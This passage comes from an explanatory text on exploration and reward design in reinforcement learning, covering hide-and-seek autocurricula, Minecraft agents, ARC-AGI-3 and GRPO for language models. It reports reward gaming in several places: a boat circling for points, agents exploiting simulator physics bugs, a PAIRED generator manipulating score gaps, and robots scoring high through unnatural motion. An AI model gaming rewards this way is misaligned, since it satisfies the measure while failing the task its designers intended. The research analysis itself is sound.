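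They have good reason to accept the risk. Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, compared sparse and dense rewards for training a pair of simulated robot hands on ten tasks, such as closing a door, stacking blocks and catching an object. The sparse reward indicated only whether the hands had succeeded. Language models wrote the dense rewards as short programs. Both used the same training settings.

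With the sparse reward, the average success rate was 1.4%, and the best result on any task was 6%. With the best dense rewards, the average was 91.8%. The comparison slightly favors the dense rewards because each of their results is the best of up to 128 candidates, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

However, a dense reward, such as the distance score in the hard maze, doesn't guarantee progress. On one of the catching tasks, one of the search methods had a success rate of zero after trying its candidates. Sowerby and colleagues found that some subgoal rewards slowed learning in their small line of states.

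### Searching for a reward automatically

Since a good dense reward is hard to write by hand, researchers have begun to automate the trial and error. A language model reads the task description and the simulator's code and writes a reward program. A new agent trains on that reward, and the system measures how well the agent does on the real task. The language model then revises the program based on the result. Each trial can take hours, so the total time depends mainly on how many reward programs are tested.

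The methods differ mainly in which earlier candidates they build on. As Li and colleagues describe them, Eureka takes the best candidate from the last batch and improves it. REvolve keeps a population, picks parents by score, and alters or combines them. RF-Agent arranges candidates in a tree and expands the one with the highest upper confidence bound, the rule that UCB algorithms use to choose an arm. In tests with a tree-search method of this kind on seven of the hand tasks, 77% of the 684 candidates neither improved on the best so far nor appeared in any later prompt, so the results of hundreds of training runs went unused.

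Li and colleagues' system, ARBO, keeps everything. A language-model agent can look up every past reward program, its score, its training curves and any error messages, and it keeps notes on what it thinks went wrong. It can't alter the recorded results or run the evaluation itself. With the same language model and the same limit on candidates, the average success rates on the hand tasks were:

| Search method | Average success |
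|---|---|
| R★ | 64.0% |
| REvolve | 65.5% |
| RF-Agent | 70.7% |
| ShinkaEvolve | 74.1% |
| Eureka | 79.2% |
| ARBO | 91.8% |

After 64 candidates, ARBO had already beaten the final results of all the others. Its advantage was largest in running a simulated power grid, where feedback was sparsest, and almost zero in controlling traffic signals, where delays gave feedback at every step.

An agent searching for a better reward can also explore too little. Li and colleagues expected that an unsupervised agent might keep refining its best reward, so they used a fixed schedule to determine when it explores. In the first rounds, the agent must write new rewards from scratch. It then refines the best one until several rounds pass without improvement, after which it must write new ones again. On the power grid, removing the exploration rounds lost most of the gain, and so did replacing the whole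 system with an ordinary coding agent. On the traffic task, neither change made a difference. ARBO also needs a capable language model, since a model without step-by-step reasoning achieved almost no improvement.

This kind of search can detect a reward that makes an agent go in circles if the final test measures the right thing. If the test were the share of races completed, a CoastRunners agent that never finished would score zero. If the test were the game's own score, the search would select whichever reward led the agent to earn the most points by circling. Li and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in ARBO, which takes only text as input and so can fail to detect when a robot gets a high score by moving unnaturally.

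## Hide-and-seek: opponents that make new tools worth trying

An opponent that is also learning keeps changing, unlike a maze or a racecourse, so an agent's reward can start to vary again without any change to the rules. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) tested how far this can go in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, where two teams of agents played hundreds of millions of games of hide-and-seek. An autocurriculum is a series of challenges that learning agents create for one another.

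### The rules

Each team has one to three agents, which play in a simulated space with walls, rooms, movable boxes and ramps. Agents can move, grab and drag objects, and lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

A game lasts 240 steps. During the first 96, the preparation phase, nobody receives a reward and the seekers can't move, so the hiders have time to run away or rearrange the objects. On each of the other 144 steps, the hiders get +1 if all of them are out of the seekers' sight and −1 if the seekers can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. The only other reward is a penalty for going too far outside the play area, so an agent gets no reward for moving a box or climbing a ramp.

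Both teams learn with PPO by playing against each other, which researchers call self-play.

### Six stages of strategy

| Team | Strategy | Games played before it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Chasing and running away | few |
| Hiders | Building shelters from boxes and locking them | 25 million |
| Seekers | Climbing into shelters with a ramp | 100 million |
| Hiders | Moving the ramps away and locking them | 110 million |
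| Seekers | Riding on top of a box ("box surfing") | 380 million |
| Hiders | Locking every box before building a shelter | over 380 million |

The researchers expected the locked ramps to be the last stage, because the seekers seemed to have no tools left. But the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. This works because the simulator lets an agent move itself even when it isn't on the ground, and a box moves with the agent holding it.

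Agents also found ways to use the objects by exploiting flaws in the simulated physics. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe hiders that pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, so that it passed through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Some seekers ran at a wall with a ramp and launched themselves into the air.

### What each team has to gain

If the seekers can see a hider on a fraction q of the 144 scored steps, the hiders' average reward per scored step is 1 − 2q and the seekers' is 2q − 1.

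| q | Hiders' average reward | Seekers' average reward | Most the hiders could gain | Most the seekers could gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | +0.8 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | +1 | 2 | 0 |

In the first row, both teams receive a constant reward. The hiders already get the highest reward the game allows, so no tool can increase it. The seekers get the lowest, so a failed experiment can't lower it. By contrast, a robot that stands still for a survival bonus risks thousands of points by trying to walk, and the circling boat gives up points whenever it leaves its loop.

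The seekers' algorithm still can't favour the ramp until one of them has used it successfully. PPO reinforces an action according to its advantage, which is how much better the result was than expected. As long as every game brings the seekers −144, no action has led to a better result than any other. If a seeker then happens to get over a wall and sees the hiders for the last 44 steps, its undiscounted return is −100 + 44 = −56. That is 88 more than usual, so the update makes the actions that led to it more likely.

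The seekers' success then makes the hiders' reward vary. If the seekers see a hider on 1% of steps, a perfect defence would raise the hiders' average reward by only 0.02 per step, but if they see one on 50% of steps, the gain would be 1. The hiders now do better in games where the ramps happen to be out of the seekers' reach, and their algorithm can learn from the difference.

In the real games, team sizes and layouts varied, and neither team won every time. Baker and colleagues note that a new skill doesn't always show up in a team's average reward. For example, the hiders' reward kept falling after they began building shelters, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to finish a shelter.

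### Exploration bonuses with the same objects

Baker and colleagues also trained agents in this setting without the game. The agents' only reward was a count-based exploration bonus for reaching rarely visited states. They moved the boxes often when a state included only the boxes' positions on the floor, but much less when it also included rotation and speed, or everything a hide-and-seek agent observes. This is probably because almost every such state is new, as with exact counts of game screens, so moving a box adds little reward. Random network distillation did better than counting when the state included everything.

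The bonus agents moved objects around with no obvious purpose, while the hide-and-seek agents built shelters. OpenAI concluded that competition is the more promising way to teach skills that people would recognize as useful, especially in larger environments. But the comparison favours competition, because the designers built a game in which boxes and ramps affect who wins. The bonus agents had nobody to hide from, so they had no use for a shelter.

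### Did the agents understand the objects?

The researchers then gave the hide-and-seek agents five new tasks and let them continue learning. They compared these agents with agents that had first trained on the count-based bonus and with agents that started from scratch.

| New task | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both other groups |
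| Lock several boxes in an order the agent must discover | Slightly better than both |
| Move boxes onto marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Count objects that have moved out of sight | Slightly worse than the bonus agents |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as agents that started from scratch, but slightly slower to learn |

The hide-and-seek agents did best on three of the five tasks, but their advantage was small. They had already built shelters in millions of games, yet that experience didn't help when they had to build one around a cylinder instead of themselves.

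OpenAI suspects that the agents' skills were too tied to the original game to reuse after a little extra training. The agents used objects very effectively in several ways, such as climbing a ramp to get over a wall, but these tests give little evidence that they understood boxes and ramps well enough in general to use them for a new purpose.

### How long a discovery takes

With the standard setup, agents took 132.3 million games (31.7 billion steps) and 34 hours on OpenAI's computers to reach the stage where hiders lock the ramps away. Batches of 32,000 or more samples per update were enough to reach that stage, but agents trained with batches of 8,000 or 16,000 never did in the games allowed.

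Competition gives the losing team something to gain from a tool, but the first successful use still depends on chance. The agents choose their actions partly at random, and a small entropy bonus keeps them varied. If an accidental ramp crossing happened once in a million games, seekers would have about 75 examples to learn from in 75 million games. Box surfing took far longer, first appearing 270 million games after the hiders' defence against ramps, although the seekers had plenty to gain throughout.

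Choosing better starting positions can reduce the training needed. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) used a simpler version of the game that has four stages instead of six. It has two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. The paper's method starts many games from selected positions that agents have reached before, and its agents went through all four stages with half the samples ordinary self-play needed.

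Agents that already know what a ramp is for can learn to use one much sooner. *AgentGarten* (2026) describes a one-against-one version in which pretrained models see the game through generated images and act by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, both sides write down lessons for the next round. The hiders built shelters by round 4 (within 20 games), and the seekers used a ramp to climb over walls by round 10 (within 50 games). In one game, a seeker jumped and fell short, so it moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

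The researchers warn against comparing the learning speeds directly, because the 2019 agents started with random weights and the new ones had already learned about tools from large amounts of existing data. The result also comes from a single recorded run. Still, an agent that knows people use ramps to climb can choose to try one, while the 2019 seekers had to discover this use by chance.

### When competition stops helping

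Competition can stall when one team finds a strategy that the other can't counter. Early versions of hide-and-seek had no boundary. Dharna and colleagues report that the hiders learned to grab a wall panel and run backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The hiders always won, so the seekers received −1 whatever they tried. The researchers had to add outer walls and a penalty for leaving the play area before more complicated strategies could develop.

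An opponent that never changes causes a similar problem, because a learner that can beat it every time has no reason to improve. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models on competitive text games and found that those trained against a fixed opponent learned to exploit its predictable play, while those trained by self-play kept improving at reasoning.

Self-play can also cycle through the same strategies without improving, as *DiffFP* (2025) explains with rock-paper-scissors. If each new version learns only to beat the previous one, paper replaces rock, scissors replaces paper, and rock replaces scissors. Even in games without such cycles, self-play can get stuck in a local optimum.

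One remedy is to keep the old opponents. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. Each new program had to do well against all the earlier ones. Programs optimized against a single opponent were brittle, and on average each beat only about 28% of a set of human-written programs. Programs optimized against all the earlier ones did better against opponents they had never met as the rounds went on.

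Keeping every opponent also weakens the pressure to find something new. The newest program is one of ten opponents in round 10 and one of a hundred in round 100, so each addition changes the objective less. Separate runs also became more alike in behaviour as the rounds went on.

### Generating tasks at the right difficulty

A program that sets tasks can take the opponent's place. If its reward is the negative of the learner's return, it does best by setting impossible tasks. The learner then fails whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn from.

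*Kinetix* (2024), which trains agents on generated physics puzzles, describes an alternative called learnability. If an agent solves a task with probability p, the task's learnability is

p(1 − p).

This is the variance of a reward that is 1 for success and 0 for failure. It is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time, and falls to 0.09 when the agent succeeds 10% of the time. Tasks that the agent always solves or never solves score zero because their reward is constant.

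PAIRED, another method, has two agents attempt each task and rewards the task generator for the difference between their scores. The generator gets no reward for trivial or impossible tasks, because both agents score the same on them. But Dharna and colleagues report that PAIRED failed in a robotics experiment where the generator could change the resistance of a robot's joints during an episode. The generator apparently learned to tell the two agents apart and made the task easy for one and very hard for the other. This widened the gap between their scores without producing useful training.

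Language models can play both roles, with one copy (the proposer) writing problems and another (the solver) attempting them. *CompassPlay* (2026) gives a common reward for the proposer. If the solver succeeds on a share s of its attempts, the proposer gets 1 − s, provided that s is neither 0 nor 1. Otherwise it gets nothing. With k independent attempts, each succeeding with probability p, the proposer's expected reward is

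(1 − p) − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For eight attempts, this is highest when p is about 0.26. The proposer therefore earns the most reward from problems that the solver gets right roughly a quarter of the time, which are harder than the ones that score highest on learnability. As the solver improves, those problems become easy and stop earning reward, so the proposer has to write harder ones. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) uses this pressure to make its proposer explore further and combine more steps into each task.

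In practice, the proposer often stops producing varied problems. *SPADE* (2026) notes that R-Zero, an earlier system with separate proposer and solver models, stopped improving after a few rounds. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that the variety of the proposer's problems stagnated at about the same point as the solver's progress. Standard measures of variety in wording did not detect this, because a proposer can change its phrasing while its problems still require much the same reasoning.

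Software repair has a similar problem. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) trains one model both to put bugs into programs and to fix them. With a basic prompt, the model drifted into making superficial one-line bugs. More elaborate ways of creating bugs worked better, and training the model in both roles beat training it only to repair bugs saved from earlier rounds.

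The tasks also have to be valid. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) trained a proposer to write Python functions and a solver to predict their output. When the researchers removed the filter on proposed tasks, training collapsed and didn't recover under any of the reward designs they tried. Hide-and-seek needs such a filter less because the simulator enforces the rules, though its agents still exploited errors in the physics.

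Generating whole games keeps this advantage if the code that decides the winner is reliable. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 26 new two-player games. A second model independently programmed each game from the same description, and the researchers rejected any game whose two versions gave different results. With changes to rules, board sizes and notation, they ended up with 336 variants.

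They first trained a model with 4 billion parameters to imitate a larger model playing these games, which raised its average score on 13 reasoning tests from 45.5 to 62.5. Self-play then raised it to 64.9, so competition contributed 2.4 points of the improvement and imitation the other 17. Imitation with the same amount of training on only SPIRAL's three games reached 60.6, so the new games made a modest difference.

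## Minecraft: one-time rewards for each new item

Minecraft is a video game set in randomly generated worlds of one-metre blocks. A tool in Minecraft is worth making because it lets the player obtain the next material, whereas the ramp in hide-and-seek became worth using because of what the other team did. Researchers have long used collecting a diamond in Minecraft as a test of exploration. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to do it, or 24,000 actions at 20 per second.

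### From wood to diamond

The player starts with nothing and has to obtain 12 items: a log, planks, sticks, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and finally a diamond. The player gets logs from trees, turns them into planks and sticks, and uses these to make a wooden pickaxe, which can mine stone. A stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, a furnace smelts the ore into ingots, and only an iron pickaxe can mine a diamond.

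Most steps toward a diamond require several of the same item. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) give their agent a list of tasks totaling 72 items before the first diamond, including eight pieces of cobblestone for the furnace and three ingots for the last pickaxe.

In Minecraft, what an object lets an agent do (its affordances) depends on what the agent is carrying. If the agent breaks a block of diamond ore with a stone pickaxe, it gets nothing, so a single trial makes the action look worthless. With an iron pickaxe, the same action completes the task. The agent therefore has to try each action more than once, with different tools, and the game has more than 400 kinds of item that it could be carrying.

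### Three ways to reward the same chain

The simplest reward is 1 for a diamond and 0 for everything else. Suppose an agent must collect 12 items in order, ending with the diamond, and has a 1 in 100 chance per episode of finding each item by chance once it has the earlier ones. It then needs 100¹², or 10²⁴, episodes on average to find its first diamond, and every reward before that is zero.

A second scheme gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent obtains each item in an episode. The agent can learn to get logs reliably before it has made a plank, and then search for planks with logs in hand. At the same odds, finding every item in the chain takes about 1,200 episodes of searching, plus the training between discoveries. Go-Explore similarly reduces the searching needed by restoring saved games.

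The third scheme gives a reward of 1 each time the agent gets an item, including repeats. This can make the diamond not worth looking for. Suppose an episode lasts 36,000 steps, or 30 minutes, and the agent can gather a log every 100 steps. The table compares its undiscounted return from two plans.

| Reward | Gather logs throughout | Get a diamond in 20 minutes, then stop |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond only | 0 | 1 |
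| First of each item per episode | 1 | 12 |
| Every item, every time | 360 | 73 |

Under the repeatable reward, even an agent that knows the whole route should keep gathering logs instead of going for the diamond. If it found the diamond and spent the last ten minutes gathering logs, it would earn only 193. To change this, the designer would have to make a diamond worth more than 168 logs. Turning a log into four planks would earn the agent another 4, which makes wood even more attractive.

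Discounting leads to the same choice over much shorter stretches. With γ = 0.997, an agent that has just taken a log can expect a return of 2.86 from gathering more. If getting the next new item takes 300 steps and the agent then goes back to the trees, leaving is worth 1.57, so the agent stays, as the CoastRunners boat kept circling. Under the one-time reward, more logs earn nothing by themselves and the new item is worth 0.41, so the agent leaves.

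The same discount factor is also a problem for the diamond-only reward. A diamond 24,000 steps away has a discounted value of about 5 × 10⁻³², so even an agent that had already found one would have almost no reason to start looking for another. Rewards along the way give the agent nearer goals.

The one-time reward for each item must reset at the start of every episode. If the agent received it only once in all of training, it would soon have no reason to gather the wood that everything else requires. Exploration bonuses that fade over training have the same weakness.

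### How DreamerV3 found diamonds

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) used the one-time scheme to train DreamerV3. Besides the 12 item rewards, the agent's reward fell by 0.01 for each heart of health it lost and rose by 0.01 for each one it regained, so it could not gain net reward by repeatedly getting hurt and recovering.

The agent saw a small image of the game, along with its health and inventory. It also received the largest number of each item it had held at once so far in the episode, so it could tell which rewards it had already collected. Without that record, the same action in the same place could earn a reward of 1 or 0, and the agent could not see why.

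DreamerV3 has three neural networks: a world model, an actor and a critic. The world model learns from the agent's past steps to predict the outcome of an action, including the reward and whether the episode will continue. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates returns. The actor and critic train on sequences of about 16 steps that the world model predicts, and the critic's estimate accounts for rewards beyond the end of each sequence.

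The world model helps when rewards are rare. It trains partly by reconstructing the images the agent has seen, so it can learn how blocks and tools behave even while every reward is zero. In tests on 14 varied tasks, DreamerV3's performance depended mostly on this reconstruction and much less on what the world model learned from predicting rewards and values. Once the agent has found a new item, it can practise the steps around it in many predicted sequences without finding it again each time.

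The world model doesn't give the agent a bonus for unfamiliar places, though. DreamerV3 explores through an entropy bonus, with a weight of 0.0003 on every task. Its actor is trained to increase

(R − v)/max(1, S) × log π(a) + 0.0003 × H.

Here R is the return in a predicted sequence, v is the critic's estimate, π(a) is the probability of the action taken, and H is the policy's entropy. S is the spread of recent returns from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Dividing by S keeps large rewards from overwhelming the entropy bonus.

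When rewards are rare, S can be close to zero, and dividing by it would magnify small errors in the estimates. If S were 0.001, for example, the errors would become a thousand times larger and outweigh the entropy bonus. Hafner and colleagues therefore never divide by less than 1. If all returns are equal and the critic predicts them correctly, only the entropy bonus still affects the policy. With 25 actions, that bonus is at most about 0.001 per step, so a reward of 1 for a new item easily outweighs it.

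The agent found at least one diamond within 100 million steps in all ten training runs. At 20 steps per second, that is about 58 days of play. Scientific American (2025) gives it as about nine days of continuous play, but each run used 64 copies of the game at once.

Finding a diamond once is much easier than finding one regularly. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that DreamerV3 agents obtained diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes by the end of training. Their average return was 9.1, compared with 7.1 for IMPALA, 6.3 for Rainbow and 5.1 for PPO. Some of these other agents made iron pickaxes, but none found a diamond. They had the same one-time rewards, so the reward scheme alone doesn't explain DreamerV3's success.

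DreamerV3 learned without human recordings or a planned series of easier tasks, but the researchers still gave it a lot of help. The 12 rewarded items were useful steps picked out from hundreds of possible ones. The agent could also craft an item with a single action, whereas a human player has to arrange the materials with a mouse.

Blocks also broke within a few steps. The researchers estimate that in the ordinary game, an agent would have to hold the button for 400 steps to break a wooden block. An agent choosing at random among 25 actions would do this with a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰. They argue that holding down a button isn't what makes Minecraft an interesting problem. But the 12 rewards depend heavily on the controls, since an agent that can't break the first block receives none of them.

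### Starting from human play

An agent can avoid this search by copying people who already know how to play. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) did this with about 70,000 hours of online Minecraft videos. The videos didn't record which keys the players pressed, so the researchers hired people to play while a program logged their actions. They trained a network on 1,962 hours of these recordings to infer each action from the images before and after it. The network identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy. They used it to label the online videos, then trained a policy to imitate the labelled play.

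The agent used an ordinary mouse and keyboard. The paper estimates that chopping one log takes 60 steps, fewer than the DreamerV3 estimate, but an agent that pressed the button at random half the time would succeed about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. The agent instead learned to chop trees by imitating people in videos. It made 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the hired players. After further training with reinforcement learning, it got as far as making diamond tools.

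This approach uses demonstrations in place of early exploration. Reinforcement learning starts from a policy that already obtains some rewards, so it can learn from differences in reward between actions. VPT still needed about 194,000 hours of practice in the game, according to Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap.

Dreamer 4 never practiced in the game. It learned from 2,541 hours of gameplay recorded by the players hired for VPT. It first trained a world model on the recordings, then learned to imitate the players, and finally improved its policy by reinforcement learning inside the world model. The rewards came from completing 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a furnace, whose completion was marked in the recordings.

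In its final training stage, Dreamer 4 replaces DreamerV3's entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from the imitated human policy. This penalty keeps the agent close to actions whose results the world model was trained on. It probably also makes it hard for the agent to discover a technique that none of the recorded players used, because the world model would have no examples of its results.

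The researchers tested each agent in 1,000 hour-long episodes. The table shows the percentage in which it obtained each item.

| Item | VPT, imitation only | Imitation from scratch | Imitation with the world model | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3 | 97.3 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0.0 | 86.5 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 53.8 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.6 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
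| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Reinforcement learning barely improved success rates for the early items, which imitation already handled well, but it raised the rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9% to 29%. The agent obtained diamonds in only seven episodes. Its diamond rate isn't comparable with DreamerV3's 0.4%, because DreamerV3's episodes were half as long but had faster block breaking and simpler crafting.

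Dreamer 4 also didn't have to work out the order of the steps, because a program gave it one task at a time from the list during each test. The imitating agent with the world model made an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of episodes when it received the current task, and in only 0.1% when it didn't.

### Which achievements agents miss

Minecraft is slow to run, so researchers often compare rewards and bonuses in simpler versions of it. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a two-dimensional game with 22 achievements, such as drinking water, defeating a zombie and collecting a diamond. An agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode. It also gets 0.1 for each health point it gains and −0.1 for each one it loses. If it tries to make a tool without the right materials, nothing happens.

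Hafner trained some agents with these rewards and others with only an exploration bonus, for a million steps each. The score combines the success rates sᵢ for the 22 achievements, in per cent:

S = exp[(1/22) Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)] − 1.

This formula favours agents that achieve many different things. Raising the success rate for collecting a diamond from 0% to 1% of episodes doubles that achievement's factor, 1 + sᵢ, while raising the rate for collecting wood from 90% to 95% increases its factor by only about 5%.

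| Player | What it was rewarded for | Score | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | 50.5% | 14.3 |
| DreamerV2 | Achievements | 10.0% | 9.0 |
| PPO | Achievements | 4.6% | 4.2 |
| Rainbow | Achievements | 4.3% | 5.0 |
| Plan2Explore | Novelty | 2.1% | 2.1 |
| RND | Novelty | 2.0% | 0.7 |
| Random actions | – | 1.6% | 2.1 |

Rainbow learned to drink and find food. PPO also made stone tools and collected coal, but rarely. DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, did these things more often and sometimes grew and ate fruit. As in Minecraft, the later steps are hard because they depend on many earlier ones.

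The agents with only a novelty bonus scored barely higher than random play, and RND had a lower average return than random play, although the results varied widely between runs. Crafter generates a new world for every episode, so an agent can find unfamiliar views just by walking around. A bonus for such views gives it little reason to collect stone and stand next to a table, whereas the achievement reward is tied directly to the result. Hafner's comparison doesn't show whether adding a novelty bonus to the achievement rewards would help.

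Researchers have tested that combination in Craftax, a faster and larger game that draws on Crafter and the dungeon game NetHack. *Craftax* (2024) includes tests of RND and of a bonus for errors in a learned model of the game, as well as tests of E3B, which rewards novelty within the current episode instead of over all of training. E3B's bonus therefore returns in each new world, as the one-time item rewards do, but designers don't have to list the useful items.

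*Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) compares PPO and RND with and without an entropy bonus in Craftax, a game with a long chain of tools, using five runs of a billion steps for each version. RND did worse without the entropy bonus, so rewarding novelty did not replace the need for varied actions. The paper's own method, RePPO, used neither a novelty bonus nor an entropy bonus, but it did about as well as the versions with bonuses and kept its policy's entropy higher than the comparison agents did. An agent can therefore keep varying its actions without an explicit bonus.

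### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

In Crafter, each action has a fixed meaning and the reward shows which achievements are useful. ARC-AGI-3, a set of short games released in March 2026, has neither fixed action meanings nor a reward of this kind. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report by the organizers, lists exploration, planning, memory and working out the goal among the abilities they wanted to test.

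In the games described in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), an agent sees one or more coloured grids of 64 × 64 squares, the available inputs and its progress through the levels. The inputs can include directions, clicks on a square and undo. The agent is not told what the objects are, what each input does to them or how to complete a level. Language models playing these games have to learn this from the results of their own actions, as they do in text bandits.

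Exploration uses actions, which can lower an agent's score, but the agent needs to explore to complete a level. According to *VISTA* (2026), an agent gets full credit for completing a level in as many actions as first-time human players needed, up to 115% for using fewer, and partial credit for using more. It gets nothing for an unfinished level. If people needed 50 actions, an agent can use 20 to test the controls and 30 to solve the level and still get full credit. If it skips the testing and never works out the controls, it gets none. The human players also had to learn the rules, so their count already includes some testing.

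An agent that explores well can still score low if it misreads the grid. *DiG-bench* (2026) therefore presents text games that imitate the logic of five ARC-AGI-3 games. Text can't reproduce the puzzles exactly because some of their logic is spatial, so these games give only a rough idea of how hard the rules are to discover.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software around the model. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, the harness controls the model's context and memory, provides its tools and organizes its planning, and the test doesn't specify how it should do any of this. In the *VISTA* tests on the 25 public games, Claude Opus 5.0 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol ran in OpenAI's Codex, so a difference between their scores could come from the software as well as the models.

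The context holds what the agent has already tried and what happened. An agent that loses this record has to repeat its tests or guess, so a low score may come from a poor record of its trials rather than from too few trials.

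## Language models trained on groups of answers with equal rewards

Language models can also learn by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with a known result or coding problems with tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes its reasoning and a final answer, and the program typically gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The model's policy chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, given the problem and the text so far. This training changes the model's weights, unlike the bandit games that models play through a prompt.

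The reward is sparse because an answer can run to thousands of tokens but earns a single reward at the end. A correct answer is also more informative on a hard problem than on an easy one, so the training method needs a baseline to compare the reward with.

### Scoring an answer against its group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, takes its baseline from other answers to the same problem. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University on a later variant, sets out the calculation. The model writes a group of answers, the program scores each one, and answer i receives the advantage

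Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Every token in the answer gets this advantage. The update makes the tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. GRPO derives from PPO, which needs an extra network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead.

If one of eight answers is correct, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.875/0.331 = 2.65.

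| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

In the first and last rows, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (Programs add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) The rewards therefore don't make the model more or less likely to repeat any of its answers to that problem.

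Subtracting the mean also cancels any constant added to every reward. DAPO gives wrong answers a reward of −1 instead of 0, which leaves the table unchanged. GRPO keeps no estimates for untried answers, so a constant penalty can't encourage exploration the way it did for the greedy maze agent.

### How often all the answers score the same

Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt. The chance that eight independent answers are all correct or all wrong is

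p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

| Pass rate p | Uniform group of 8 | Uniform group of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 85.1% |
| 0.1 | 43.0% | 18.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 66.3% | 44.0% |

With two answers per problem and a pass rate of p, the chance of a mixed group (one right answer and one wrong) is 2p(1 − p), twice the learnability score that some task generators use. Larger groups raise this chance most at moderate pass rates and very little at a pass rate of 0.001.

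Successful training makes groups with equal rewards more common. *DAPO* reports that the share of problems with only correct answers kept growing during training, so fewer problems in each batch contributed to the update, making it smaller and noisier.

Groups of answers that are all correct and groups that are all wrong both produce zero advantages. A model that always solves a problem already earns the highest possible reward on it, like the hiders that nobody could find. But if the model never solves the problem, a better policy may exist and the reward provides no information about how to find it, as with the maze agent before it first reaches the goal. At a pass rate of 0.01, the model needs about 13 groups of eight on average to get one containing both correct and wrong answers, and at 0.001 it needs about 125.

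A model can also fall into constant failure after doing well. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters using Clip-Cov, a variant of GRPO that limits the updates most likely to make the policy less varied. Its accuracy on the maths test MATH500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. The answers had grown to the length limit, and the share that gave a final answer in the required format had dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Most updates around that time had no differences in reward to learn from.

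### How common solutions crowd out rare ones

Mixed groups do teach the model something, but they favour the solutions it already uses most. All the correct answers in a group have the same advantage, however common or unusual their method. Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup (2026), in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization*, add up the credit for each method. If solution m appears nₘ times in a group where each correct answer has advantage A⁺, its total credit is

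Cₘ = nₘA⁺.

Suppose five of eight answers solve a problem with algebra, one solves it with a diagram and two are wrong. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.58, so algebra gets a total of 2.89 and the diagram gets 0.58. In a simplified policy with one adjustable score per solution, a step of size η multiplies the odds of algebra against the diagram by e^(η × 0.58 × 4). With η = 0.1, odds of 5 to 1 become 6.3 to 1, and the next group will probably contain more algebra.

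A rare solution often gets no credit. If the model uses it 2% of the time, it is missing from 85% of groups of eight answers, and training on those groups can only reinforce other solutions.

Unlike Kaelbling and colleagues' two-action learner, which settled on one action by luck, GRPO favours the more common solution on average.

Equal rewards don't necessarily narrow the range of correct solutions a model produces. Jin and colleagues describe an idealized update that multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that depends only on its advantage, which would leave the odds between two correct solutions unchanged. The narrowing comes from ordinary gradient steps, which add up credit over the answers the model happened to sample.

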